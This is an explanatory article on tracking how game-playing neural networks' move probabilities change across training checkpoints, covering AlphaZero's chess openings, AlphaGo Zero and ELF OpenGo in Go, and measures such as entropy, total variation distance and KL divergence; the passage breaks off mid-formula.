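# Measuring how a game-playing model's move preferences change during training

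## What is measured and how

A neural network that plays a board game assigns a probability to each move it could make in a position. These probabilities are its move preferences, and training changes them. Researchers can track the changes by saving copies of the network at intervals during training and running every copy on the same positions. This shows which moves gained or lost probability, and when. Such studies exist for Go, chess, Hex and Atari video games.

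After the chess move 1.e4, in which White advances the king's pawn two squares, Black has twenty legal replies. AlphaZero, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, starts with an untrained network that gives them almost equal probabilities, so the pawn moves c5, c6, e5 and e6, all popular with human players, together receive about 20%. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) ran copies of the network from later in training on the same position. By about 60,000 training steps, each of which is one update of the network's parameters, those four replies received about 80%. Because the position is the same, the whole shift comes from the updates.

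### The network, the search and the training loop

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns two things, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write as

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, p is a list of move probabilities, and v is the value, the network's estimate of the game's outcome on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). The part of the network that produces p is called the policy network. In AlphaZero, it is a small branch at the end of a long stack of layers that the network also uses to compute v.

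Before each move, AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations in repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and descends move by move, favouring moves with a high probability from the policy network, a high average value in the simulations so far, and few visits. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the average value of every move on the path. Silver and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in training. The search distribution, written π, is the share of visits that each available move has received by the end of the search. For example, a move with 480 of 800 visits has a share of 0.60.

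The prior is the set of probabilities that the policy network gives to moves before any search. The journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) explains that it has this name because the search starts from this distribution and updates it. The updated distribution can differ greatly from the prior. Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) illustrates what search adds with the Greek gift, a well-known sacrifice in which White's bishop takes a pawn next to the castled king. Without calculation, the position looks slightly better for White, with equal material. A few moves of calculation, beginning 1.Bxh7+ Kxh7 2.Ng5+, show that White gives checkmate or wins material. Klein's example is about evaluating a position, but search can also change the probability of a move. A sacrifice with a prior of 5% may receive most of the visits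 once the search reaches the positions that follow it.

Training runs on self-play. The system plays both sides of a game, picks each move by tree search, and stores every position together with its search distribution and the eventual result z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises a prior that differs from the search distribution, and the last penalises large parameters. The updated network then plays the next games, where its searches start from better priors and values and supply new training targets. DeepMind (2017) described this loop for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play, and AlphaZero applied it to chess and shogi. Each of McGrath and colleagues' training runs lasted a million steps. Each step used 4,096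 positions drawn from the latest million, and self-play switched to the latest copy of the network every 1,000 steps.

The middle term of the loss trains the prior to predict where the search will spend its visits, which is slightly different from predicting which move wins. A commenter in the online discussion *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* gives the example of a class of moves that usually fail but occasionally turn out very good. If the network can recognise the class but cannot pick out the good ones, all of them are worth some search, even though each is probably a mistake. A prior of 30% is therefore a forecast of the move's share of visits, not its chance of winning.

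Several more steps separate the prior from the move played. In self-play, McGrath and colleagues added random noise to the priors to widen exploration. For the first thirty plies (a ply is one move by one player), their system drew its move at random, with better odds for moves with more visits. After that, it always played the most visited move. Silver and colleagues' AlphaZero always played the most visited move in evaluation matches. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), which trains agents for chess and 9×9 Go under AlphaZero's scheme, samples only the first 8 moves. The same network can therefore produce quite different games depending on these settings.

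Some projects report playing strength with and without search separately. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives its program one rating for play from the policy network alone and another for play with a search budget of 64. Both ratings rose over the final two and a half days of training.

### From saved copies to comparable probabilities

The first step is to choose a set of test positions and use the same set for every saved copy of the network. AlphaZero's input includes the pieces on the board, the seven preceding positions, the castling rights and two move counters. The sequences 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 and 1.c4 Nf6 2.d4 lead to the same arrangement of pieces but give the network different inputs. Its move probabilities may therefore differ between the two, so the history of each test position must also be fixed.

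A study measures move preferences at checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at known training steps. McGrath and colleagues saved one every 1,000 steps, or about a thousand in a full training run. The spacing limits what a study can detect. AlphaZero's network adopted 1.e4 as an opening move within about 10,000 steps, which is 1% of its training. Saving every 1,000 steps puts ten checkpoints inside that window. With one checkpoint every 100,000 steps, the same change would look like a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints, and nobody could tell whether it had been gradual.

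Each checkpoint evaluates each position once, without search, noise or random sampling. This takes little compute compared with self-play. A hundred positions and a thousand checkpoints need 100,000 network evaluations, while a single self-play game of 80 plies, at 800 simulations a move, needs something like 64,000.

The raw output needs a correction before anyone can compare it. AlphaZero's policy network for chess has 4,672 outputs, 73 kinds of movement for each of the 64 squares, and in any given position nearly all of them are illegal. Silver and colleagues set the illegal ones to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that they again add up to 1:

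P(a | s) = p(a | s) / Σ p(b | s), where b runs over the legal moves

If an untrained network spread its output evenly over all 4,672 entries, the twenty legal first moves would together have about 0.4% of the total. Dividing each legal move's share by that combined share gives each one 5%. This correction has the minor drawback of hiding how far the network has learned the rules, which is one of the first things it learns in training. Researchers who want to track that learning can separately plot the legal moves' combined share before the division.

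Language models that play chess need one more calculation because they write a move as a string of tokens, or short pieces of text, each with its own probability. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) multiplies the token probabilities to get a score for each legal move, then divides that score by the sum of the scores for all legal moves. If the model writes out some reasoning before it moves, its move probabilities depend on that reasoning. There are too many possible reasoning texts to list, so the paper estimates the move probabilities by averaging over 128 sampled ones.

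The last step is to compare checkpoints. A researcher can compare each checkpoint with the one before it to measure how fast the preferences change, or with a single reference, such as the final checkpoint, to measure how much change remains. The two results can differ because a network whose probabilities swing back and forth changes a lot from one checkpoint to the next but little overall.

Researchers measure preferences on fixed positions because the positions that occur in self-play change during training. Suppose that Black answers 1.e4 with c5, the Sicilian Defence, 90% of the time throughout training, while White's use of 1.e4 rises from 50% to 80% of games. The share of all games that contain a Sicilian then rises from 45% to 72%, and someone who counted Sicilians would wrongly conclude that Black's preference for the defence had grown. McGrath and colleagues used a fixed set of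 human games for the same reason when they searched the network's internal layers for chess concepts. A drawback of fixed positions is that a network late in training may hardly ever reach some of them in its games and so has had little recent training on them.

Counting also gives only an estimate, whereas one pass through the network gives the exact prior probability of every legal move. If a move has a true probability of 5%, a count over 100 games has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the true probability is 0.1%, the move will be missing from about nine in ten samples of that size. Larger samples reduce this error, and Silver and colleagues, who counted the openings in AlphaZero's self-play games, had 44 million chess games from the training run. But the search, the noise and the random sampling of moves affect the counts however many games are played, so the counts describe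 the behaviour of the whole system rather than the prior. The prior is exact only for the checkpoint being measured, and a second training run from another random starting point may give different probabilities.

### Measures of change

Let P and Q be the probabilities that two checkpoints give to the legal moves in one position.

The simplest record is a curve of the probability of one move in a given position, P(a | s), plotted against the training step. It shows when the model started or stopped favouring that move. Curves for several moves can be added together, as was done to get the 80% for the four replies to 1.e4.

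Top-move agreement is coarser. The top move is the move with the highest probability, and over a set of N test positions

agreement = (positions in which P and Q have the same top move) / N

How often two checkpoints agree on the top move is the right measure of whether a network that always played its top move would now play differently. A researcher can also replace one checkpoint with a human expert and measure how often the network's top move matches the expert's choice. The measure does not account for margins, so a lead of 0.41 to 0.40 counts as much as a lead of 0.99 to 0.01.

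Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(P) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when one move has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when n legal moves share it equally. For the twenty legal first moves in chess, the maximum is 4.32 bits, which is where AlphaZero's untrained network begins. Two raised to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the moves that still have substantial probability. Because the maximum depends on the number of legal moves, a fall in entropy is meaningful only when measured on the same position. A position with the king in check and three legal replies cannot exceed 1.58 bits at any stage of training.

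Entropy belongs to a single checkpoint. To measure how far apart two checkpoints are, the total variation distance adds up the differences and halves the result:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The total variation distance between two move distributions, P and Q, is the share of probability that must shift from some moves to others to turn P into Q. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no move in common). It also equals the largest difference between P and Q in the total probability of any group of moves, so partial data can give a lower bound. The four replies to 1.e4 went from a combined 20% to 80%, so the distance between those two checkpoints in that position is at least 0.60, whatever happened to the other sixteen moves.

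The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, works with ratios instead of differences:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ (P(a) / Q(a))

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average extra surprise, in bits, for an observer who expects moves to follow Q when they really follow P. It usually differs from KL(Q‖P), and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a move that is possible under P. Researchers can use it to check whether a network has nearly ruled out moves it used to consider, a change that has little effect on total variation distance. If a move drops from 1% to 0.01% and the others grow in proportion to fill the gap, the total variation distance is about 0.01, while the KL divergence, with P as the earlier policy, is about 0.05 bits. Apart from the base of the logarithm, the policy term in AlphaZero's loss equals the entropy of the search distribution π plus KL(π‖p), where p is the network's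 prior, so for a given search result, a lower policy loss means a lower divergence.

All of this concerns one position at a time. To follow a whole opening, a researcher multiplies the probabilities along the line of play:

P(a₁, …, aₖ | s₀) = P(a₁ | s₀) × P(a₂ | s₁) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ₋₁)

where s₁ is the position after the move a₁, and so on. This joint probability is the chance that the line appears if both sides draw their moves from the prior of the same checkpoint. Three moves with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.36. Small changes add up quickly: if each of six moves loses a tenth of its probability, the line as a whole loses almost half. The number of possible lines grows even faster. At 25 moves per ply there are about a quarter of a billion six-ply continuations, so McGrath and colleagues plotted only the most probable ones, at most twenty for each starting position, and left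 the remainder as blank space in the chart. They also included only moves that human players had made at least once, which means that an opening idea new to chess would disappear into the blank.

### An example with four moves

The measures can differ on which of two changes is larger. Suppose a position has four legal moves, and an early checkpoint A assigns them the probabilities in the first row below. B and C are two possible later checkpoints.

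| Checkpoint | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Entropy (bits) | Total variation distance from A | KL divergence from A (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.74 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

From A to B, every probability changes by 0.05, so the differences add up to 0.20, half of which is 0.10. This small shift puts move 2 ahead of move 1, so top-move agreement records a change. From A to C, almost half of the probability moves, but the top move stays the same, so top-move agreement records no change. A study that reported only top moves would show the smaller shift and miss the larger one, which would be misleading for most purposes.

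Compared with A, C is a bigger change than B for most purposes, but not if the program always plays its top move. In that case, B changes the move played and C does not. If the program samples its moves from the prior, it plays move 1 about 40 times in 100 under A, 35 under B and 85 under C, so C is clearly the bigger change. C is also the bigger change if the prior guides a tree search, because the early simulations then go overwhelmingly to move 1 and the other moves get little attention unless the values strongly favor them.

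Entropy also separates the cases. It barely falls from A to B, but from A to C it drops from 1.80 to 0.85 bits, which is equivalent to going from about three and a half equally likely moves to fewer than two. But entropy cannot detect a change in which move the model favours. Reversing A's probabilities to 0.10, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.40 leaves the entropy at 1.80 bits, even though half of the probability has moved and A's least likely move is now the most likely.

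C is four and a half times as far from A as B is by total variation distance, but nearly nineteen times as far by KL divergence, mostly because move 2 is only a seventh as probable in C as in A. KL divergence also depends on direction. It is 0.89 bits from A to C but 0.65 bits from C to A, so figures from studies that use opposite directions cannot be compared.

A study with many test positions has to average the distances, and a mean of 0.05 over ten positions may come from a slight drift in all of them or a shift of 0.50 in just one, so it helps to publish the spread along with the mean. Finding out whether the later probabilities are any better requires playing games. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* trains each of its agents five times and has every checkpoint from every run play all the others in one tournament. It then fits the results to a single Elo scale, on which the gap between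 two ratings predicts the score between the players. These ratings measure only playing strength, so two checkpoints with equal ratings can still have quite different priors.

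## Go networks: expert moves and corner openings over training

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Players capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. To track a Go network's move preferences, researchers have shown it positions from expert games and recorded how often it favours the expert's move. They have also counted the sequences of moves that appear in self-play.

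### Expert moves as test positions

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained networks only to imitate human players. They used 81,000 professional games and, separately, 86,000 games between strong players on the KGS Go server. Each collection contained about 16.5 million positions, each paired with the expert's move. They set aside 1.3 million pairs for testing and another 620,000 for monitoring training, all from games the network had not trained on.

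The best network gave its highest probability to the expert's move in 41.1% of the test positions from professional games. On average, it ranked the expert's move 5.91 and gave it a probability of 0.11. For the KGS games, the figures were 44.4%, 5.21 and 0.13. The average rank depends heavily on a few positions where the network ranked the expert's move very low. When the expert's move was not first, it was often second or third, but occasionally it was between 30th and 50th. A network that ranked the expert's move first in 90 positions out of 100 and fiftieth in the other ten would also have an average rank of 5.9.

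Those figures describe finished networks, but Clark and Storkey also followed training by plotting the negative log likelihood, the average of −log p over the monitoring positions, where p is the probability the network gives the expert's move. Unlike accuracy, this measure changes with p even when the network still ranks another move first. If p rises from 5% to 20%, −log₂ p for that position falls by two bits. The curve had almost levelled off after ten passes through the training data.

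The network's input also affects how well it agrees with experts. Players often answer close to the opponent's last move, so a network that sees the previous moves can score well by choosing points near the latest one. Clark and Storkey withheld the previous moves for this reason, citing an earlier network by Sutskever and Nair whose accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without that input. Networks with different inputs are therefore hard to compare on accuracy alone.

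Among the networks trained on professional games, the one that predicted moves more accurately also played better. A smaller network with 36.8% accuracy won 71% of its games against GNU Go, a conventional program, under Chinese rules, while the network with 41.1% accuracy won 87%. This is expected when the training data come from players much stronger than the network.

### Why the better predictor lost

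The pattern did not hold for AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how accurately the network from each round of a three-day training run predicted professional moves from the GoKifu collection. For comparison, they trained a supervised network of the same design to predict moves in KGS games. They later trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days.

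| Network | Training data | Accuracy on KGS test games | Accuracy on professional games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 20 blocks of layers | KGS games | 60.4% | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, 3 days | Self-play | not reported | 49.0% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, 40 days | Self-play | not reported | 51.3% |

After its three days of training, the self-taught network was 5.3 percentage points worse than the supervised one at predicting professionals' moves, but it had become the stronger player within the first 24 hours. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy different in kind from human play.

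The training targets explain much of this. The supervised network's target puts all the probability on the move the human played, even when that move was a mistake. AlphaGo Zero's target is the search distribution, which usually favours stronger moves than the prior does. Suppose that in a position 60% of professionals play move A and 40% play move B, and that B is slightly better. A perfect imitator ranks A first and agrees with the professionals 60% of the time. If search favours B, a self-taught network will learn to rank B first, and its agreement will drop to 40% as its play improves. If A and B were equally good, the same drop in agreement would not affect its playing strength.

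The three-day AlphaGo Zero network also had more accurate value estimates. Its mean squared error in predicting the results of the professional games was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the supervised network. Silver and colleagues had trained the supervised network with a weight of only 0.01 on errors in predicting the result, to stop it from memorising the outcomes of particular games. Both players used tree search in their matches, so AlphaGo Zero benefited from better value estimates as well as a different prior. A match in which each network simply played its top move, without search, would isolate the effect of the priors. The paper gives a rating without search only for the 40-block network, which scored 3,055 Elo on its own and 5,185 with search. That gap is large enough that the outcome of a match depends only partly on the quality of the prior.

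### Corner sequences and chess openings in self-play

Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues searched AlphaGo Zero's self-play games for them and treated rotated and mirrored versions as the same sequence. They recorded when five joseki common in professional play, including the small avalanche and the attach-and-draw-back, first appeared. They also recorded which corner sequence was most frequent at different stages of training.

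A sequence's first appearance is weak evidence that the system prefers it. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, or about 68,000 an hour, so a sequence with a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in a game would turn up after about an hour and a half on average. The date of first appearance therefore indicates roughly when the system's chance of playing the sequence stopped being negligible.

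Ten hours into training, AlphaGo Zero most often played a weak corner move. At 47 hours its favourite was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner on the point three lines from each edge. Professionals also play this sequence, but AlphaGo Zero later favoured a variation that was new to them. Even these favourites were rare, because a corner can be played out in very many ways. The vertical axes on the charts of their frequencies end at 3.5% or lower, and those for the five human joseki (standard corner sequences) end at 0.4% or lower.

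AlphaGo Zero generated each batch of 25,000 games with the best network so far, and a new checkpoint replaced that network only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games. Checkpoints that failed this test generated no games, so if their preferences differed, the counts don't reflect it. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network, so its self-play games follow the training more closely.

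In the AlphaZero preprint of December 2017, Silver and colleagues plotted how the share of self-play games containing a given chess opening changed during training. They did this for the twelve openings with more than 100,000 games each in an online database of human play. AlphaZero discovered all twelve without human examples and played them frequently during training. But because the list came from human games, it would miss an opening that only AlphaZero played often. The preprint also reports that AlphaZero won a 100-game match against the chess program Stockfish from each opening. Such matches measure how well a system plays an assigned opening rather than how often it chooses that opening.

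### How a count can change when the prior does not

Suppose that White can invade a corner in a Go position, and that the prior for the invasion is 20% at every checkpoint. How often the invasion occurs in self-play depends on how many games reach the position and on the move's share of search visits. If the system picks moves in proportion to their visits, the frequency is the product of the two.

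| Case | Prior for the invasion | Games that reach the position | Search's share for the invasion | Games with the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 20% | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Later checkpoint, same search result | 20% | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Later checkpoint, search favours the invasion | 20% | 30% | 50% | 15% |

In the second case, the count halves only because fewer games reach the position, as in the Sicilian example. In the third, the position is just as rare and the prior has not moved, but the network's values for the positions after the invasion have improved, so the search visits the move more often and the count goes up. Training would then pull the prior towards 50%, so a gap of this kind may be an early sign that the prior will change.

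The noise that AlphaGo Zero adds at the start of each search has an effect too. The search begins from

P(a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a)

where p is the prior and η is a random distribution that usually puts most of its weight on a few moves. If η gives almost nothing to the invasion, its starting probability is 15% instead of 20%. If η happens to give it 80%, the starting probability is 35%. The search can overrule a bad starting point, but with a limited number of simulations some of the effect remains in the visits.

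Chance matters most for rare sequences. If a joseki appears in one game in 10,000, a batch of 25,000 games will contain it 2.5 times on average, but about one batch in nine will contain it five or more times even if the network hasn't changed. In a batch of that size, chance explains very little of a drop in frequency from 12% to 6%.

The rule for picking moves can also turn a small change in search visits into a large change in the moves played. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero sampled moves in proportion to their visits for the first 30 moves of a game, then always played the most-visited move. If two moves split the visits in a position and training lowers one move's share from 51% to 49%, that move goes from always played to never played when the position comes after move 30. Earlier in the game, the same drop would be hard to notice in counts of the moves played.

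The counts are still a valid record of what AlphaGo Zero played, and they include positions that nobody would have thought to put in a test set. To find out whether its prior for the 3-3 invasion rose before the 47th hour, one would have to run the saved networks on a fixed set of corner positions, as McGrath and colleagues later did with AlphaZero and chess openings.

### Professional moves and ladders in ELF OpenGo

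Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt AlphaZero for Go and studied one training run in detail. It lasted 1.5 million steps and used about 20 million self-play games. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, dropped tenfold after 500,000 steps and again after a million. Facebook AI Research (2019), where the team worked, also released 1,500 intermediate models, about one for every 1,000 steps, so other researchers can test them on positions they choose.

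The team's first fixed test set came from 1,000 professional games played between 2011 and 2015. The model's agreement with the professionals levelled off at about 46% after roughly 125,000 steps, about 8% of the way through training. The model kept getting stronger for the rest of training, but this measure did not reflect it. The model drew level with the team's earlier prototype at around a million steps and was winning 60% of games against it by the end. The prototype had already beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals by 20 games to 0.

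The 46% cannot be compared with AlphaGo Zero's 49.0%, because the two were measured on different collections of games. It is also unclear whether the 46% describes the model's prior or the moves it chose after search. Tian and colleagues refer to the model's predicted moves, which suggests the prior, but their validation studies by default use a search with 1,600 simulations per move.

A model's move preferences can keep changing while its agreement with professionals stays flat. Suppose a checkpoint matches the professionals' moves in 460 of 1,000 positions. By the next checkpoint, its top move has changed in 100 of the 1,000 positions, gaining 50 matches and losing 50. Agreement is still 46%. The released models make it possible to detect such changes by comparing checkpoints with each other.

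To test whether the model learned some parts of the game before others, Tian and colleagues also measured agreement separately for moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180. They expected the model to learn the endgame first. Early in training, the network's values are close to random, so the search gets reliable information only near the end of a game, where it can reach the final score. Once the network has learned from those positions, searches from a few moves earlier can use what it learned, and so on back to the opening.

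Opening moves lagged behind, but middle and late moves improved at almost the same rate, which does not fit the idea that learning spreads steadily from the end of the game to the beginning. The team traced the lag to a problem early in the run, when the model overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the training games became less varied. They describe the overall trend as weak in their discussion. Facebook AI Research made a stronger claim in its announcement, that ELF OpenGo learns in the opposite direction to humans, from the end of the game backwards. The paper's measurements support that claim only modestly.

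Some of the evidence for the lag comes from positions that changed during training. The team measured agreement twice, once against professional games and once against the prototype. The second comparison used moves from the self-play games of the model in training, so a rise in agreement could mean better moves or a shift towards positions in which the best move is easier to find. The professional games do not have this problem. But players have more reasonable choices early in a game, so the final level of agreement differs between stages of the game, and lower agreement in the opening does not by itself mean weaker play.

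Ladders were the clearest sign that AlphaGo Zero learned unevenly. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, after many ideas that people find harder. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group on every move and the other keeps escaping by adding a stone, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. The group is normally captured at the edge, but a stone already in its path, perhaps fifteen points away, can save it.

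Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder positions and recorded how often the model chose a mistaken move as training went on. The mistake rate fluctuated widely. It generally fell while the learning rate was constant, rose after each cut, and then fell again. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally reduced mistakes, but the model still made some at both settings late in training. Because the moves came from search, the test cannot show whether the increases in mistakes began in the prior or in the values. The evidence for a link with the learning rate also comes from only two cuts in a single run.

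Facebook AI Research attributes the difficulty with ladders to their length. Tree search favours moves with high probabilities, but a ladder requires a long series of correct ones. If the network gives each correct move 90%, a line of 30 has a joint probability of about 4%, and even at 99% per move it is only 74%. A person sees that every move in the chase is forced and looks straight to the end. The team suspects that the network cannot do this and instead memorises particular situations, so it needs extra training for each extra length of ladder. They did not test this directly. Grouping the ladder positions by length and plotting the prior for the correct move in each group could test it. If the team is right, the prior should rise first for the shortest ladders and later for longer ones.

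A ladder test can also detect changes that average agreement with professional moves would miss. Ladders decide the move in only a small fraction of ordinary positions, so a model can get much worse at them with hardly any effect on its overall agreement. Agreement stayed at 46% through both learning-rate cuts, while the ladder results got worse and then recovered.

### Go networks since ELF OpenGo

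Later open Go projects have greatly reduced the computation needed for training. David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, which he estimated learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF OpenGo, based on the number of network evaluations used in self-play. With nine seconds a move for each side, KataGo won 246 of 400 games against ELF's final network, a lead of 81 ± 36 Elo. The match compared the networks' playing strength, not their move preferences. Needing less computation makes it more practical to repeat a training run several times and compare the priors.

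Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, removed search from training altogether. Their program, QZero, has a network that estimates a value Q for every move and turns the values into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α), where b runs over the legal moves

The temperature α controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best moves. After five months of training on seven graphics processors, the network reached the rank of 5 dan on an online server, an estimated 2,000 to 2,100 Elo, by playing its top move without search. AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network had reached 3,055 Elo without search.

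QZero samples its self-play moves from these probabilities, except that each move has a very small minimum probability. Because it doesn't use search to choose these moves, a sequence's frequency depends only on the network's probabilities, how often games reach the position, and chance. Liu and Wang show two games played with the same set of parameters. The game in which the network always plays its top move looks like sophisticated Go, while the one in which it samples looks highly random. Someone who saw only the sampled game could easily underestimate what the network had learned.

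The probabilities also depend on α, which was 0.081. At that value, a move whose Q is 0.081 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable, and a move whose Q is 0.37 higher is about 100 times as probable. These differences in Q are small when a win is worth at least 5. Lowering α would concentrate the probability on the top moves even if the network did not change, so a comparison between checkpoints has to use the same α. Liu and Wang had planned to lower α during training but kept it constant.

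QZero's developers tracked its progress by playing the latest network against earlier ones. They did not publish curves of its move probabilities on fixed positions, but they do show games from the third and fifth months in which the network always played its top move. Two such games, one from each month, can be compared through the first move that differs, because both networks face the same positions up to that point. After that, the positions differ, so a different move no longer shows a changed preference.

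An empty Go board looks the same after any rotation or reflection, and their probability map shows the same symmetry in the network's first-move probabilities. A network that always opened on a 4-4 point, on the fourth line from the two nearest edges, would give 25% to the 4-4 point in each corner. Its entropy would be 2 bits, as if it were undecided between four different moves, so the probabilities of equivalent points have to be added together before calculating the entropy.

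## AlphaZero's chess openings over a million training steps

ELF OpenGo's developers summarized its play on thousands of professional positions as one percentage, which stayed at 46% while the model kept getting stronger. McGrath and colleagues instead picked well-known chess openings and plotted the probability AlphaZero's network gave each move during training. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, is a co-author.

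Researchers can compare AlphaZero's openings with human ones because players have recorded their games for more than five centuries. In comments to Doggers for *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, co-author Nenad Tomašev asked whether chess theory would develop the same way if history started again. Unlike human history, AlphaZero's training can be repeated from scratch as often as resources allow.

### The positions and the plots

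The team put together a set of key opening positions, including the starting position, the position after 1.e4 e5, and the Ruy Lopez (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5). For each position, they had records of how often human players had chosen each move, taken from the ChessBase game database, and of AlphaZero's prior at the checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps.

McGrath and colleagues were studying the network alone, so they used its prior without search. The plots therefore do not show which moves AlphaZero would have played in a match.

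The main plots are stacked area charts with training steps on the horizontal axis. Each move has a coloured band whose thickness shows its probability, and together the bands fill the height of the chart. Only the lowest band has a fixed baseline, so the others are easy to misread. If the bottom move's probability rises from 5% to 30%, the band above it shifts up by 25 percentage points even if its own thickness has not changed.

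The first-move plots show three training runs from different seeds, with training steps on a logarithmic scale. On an axis from 1,000 to a million steps, the stretch from 25,000 to 60,000 takes up about 13% of the width but is only 3.5% of the training. The last 900,000 steps take up a third of the width. This scale makes early changes visible, but makes slow changes late in training look more abrupt than they were.

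### Rapid changes between 25,000 and 60,000 steps

For roughly the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's prior stays close to 5% for each of White's possible first moves. The probabilities of 1.e4 and 1.d4 then rise quickly. Move preferences in the three positions that McGrath and colleagues describe in most detail begin to change at about the same time.

| Position | Legal moves | Equal share per move | Change after about 25,000 steps |
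|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 20 | 5% | 1.e4 and 1.d4 rise within about 30,000 steps |
| After 1.e4 | 20 | 5% | c5, c6, e5 and e6 together rise from 20% to 80% by about 60,000 steps |
| After 1.e4 e5 | 29 | 3.4% | 2.d4 and 2.Nf3 both rise, then 2.d4 falls and 2.Nf3 becomes the standard move |

The study gives several lengths for the period of change because each describes a different curve. The rise of 1.e4 takes about 10,000 steps, while the four replies to it take about 35,000 steps to reach a combined 80%.

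Before the change, the four replies average 5% each, the same as the other sixteen. Afterwards they average 20% each and the others 1.25%, a ratio of 16 to 1. The combined curve does not show how the four divide their 80%. If the other sixteen moves share the remaining 20% equally, the entropy is 3.12 bits when the four replies have equal shares and 1.52 bits when one has the whole 80%. The 80% is therefore good evidence that the network had stopped giving much probability to most of the weak replies, but little evidence about whether it had come to favour a single reply.

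The curve for 2.d4 is the clearest example of a preference that rose and then fell. White offers to exchange pawns in the centre at once, and after 2...exd4 3.Qxd4 Black can develop a piece and attack the queen with 3...Nc6. Chess books give this as the reason to prefer 2.Nf3, but the prior alone does not show whether the network dropped 2.d4 for the same reason. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would see a low probability at both and miss the rise between them. If 2.d4 went from 3% to 40% and back to 2%, for example, the endpoints would differ by one percentage point, although the probability had moved by a total of 75 points.

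After 60,000 steps, the network's openings change more slowly, over hundreds of thousands of steps, as new self-play games replace old ones. Late in training, its prior shifts towards 1.d4. McGrath and colleagues call this preference marked but warn against reading too much into it, because the training games are quick and include randomness added to widen exploration.

The entropy of the first-move prior also limits how strong the preference for 1.d4 can be. In the run with the lowest final entropy, 2.76 bits, no first move could have a probability above about 58%, and a move could reach that only if the other nineteen were equally likely.

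AlphaZero also favours 1.d4 in its published games. The 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues includes ten sample games against Stockfish. AlphaZero has White in eight of them and opens with 1.d4 six times, 1.Nf3 twice and never 1.e4. These games are weak evidence because the moves came from an earlier training run and from a search of up to a minute, and because Silver and colleagues selected the games.

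### Why nothing happens for 25,000 steps

A flat prior lasting 25,000 steps could be a side effect of the training set-up. Self-play starts with an untrained network, so the first training games are close to random. If the network were still training on those games at step 20,000, it would learn little preference for any opening, and the sudden change could mark the point when it stopped training on them.

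The figures that McGrath and colleagues give for the training set-up rule this out. The store of a million recent positions, used 4,096 at a time, holds fewer than 250 steps' worth of data:

1,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 244

By step 25,000, self-play has also switched to a newer network 25 times. The openings start to change long after the untrained network's games have left the training data.

The calculation rules out leftover data from the untrained network, but not varied data in general. The networks from steps 5,000 or 15,000 still had a nearly flat prior in the opening because they had not yet learned to prefer particular moves, so their games also began in many different ways.

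The rules of the search suggest why the flat period could last so long. As long as the network's values do not separate good first moves from bad ones, the visits end up roughly in proportion to the probabilities that the search starts from. Those are three-quarters prior and one-quarter noise if the runs kept AlphaGo Zero's weighting. Averaged over many games, the noise is the same for all twenty moves, so the training target for a first move a is approximately

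π(a) ≈ 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 × 1/20

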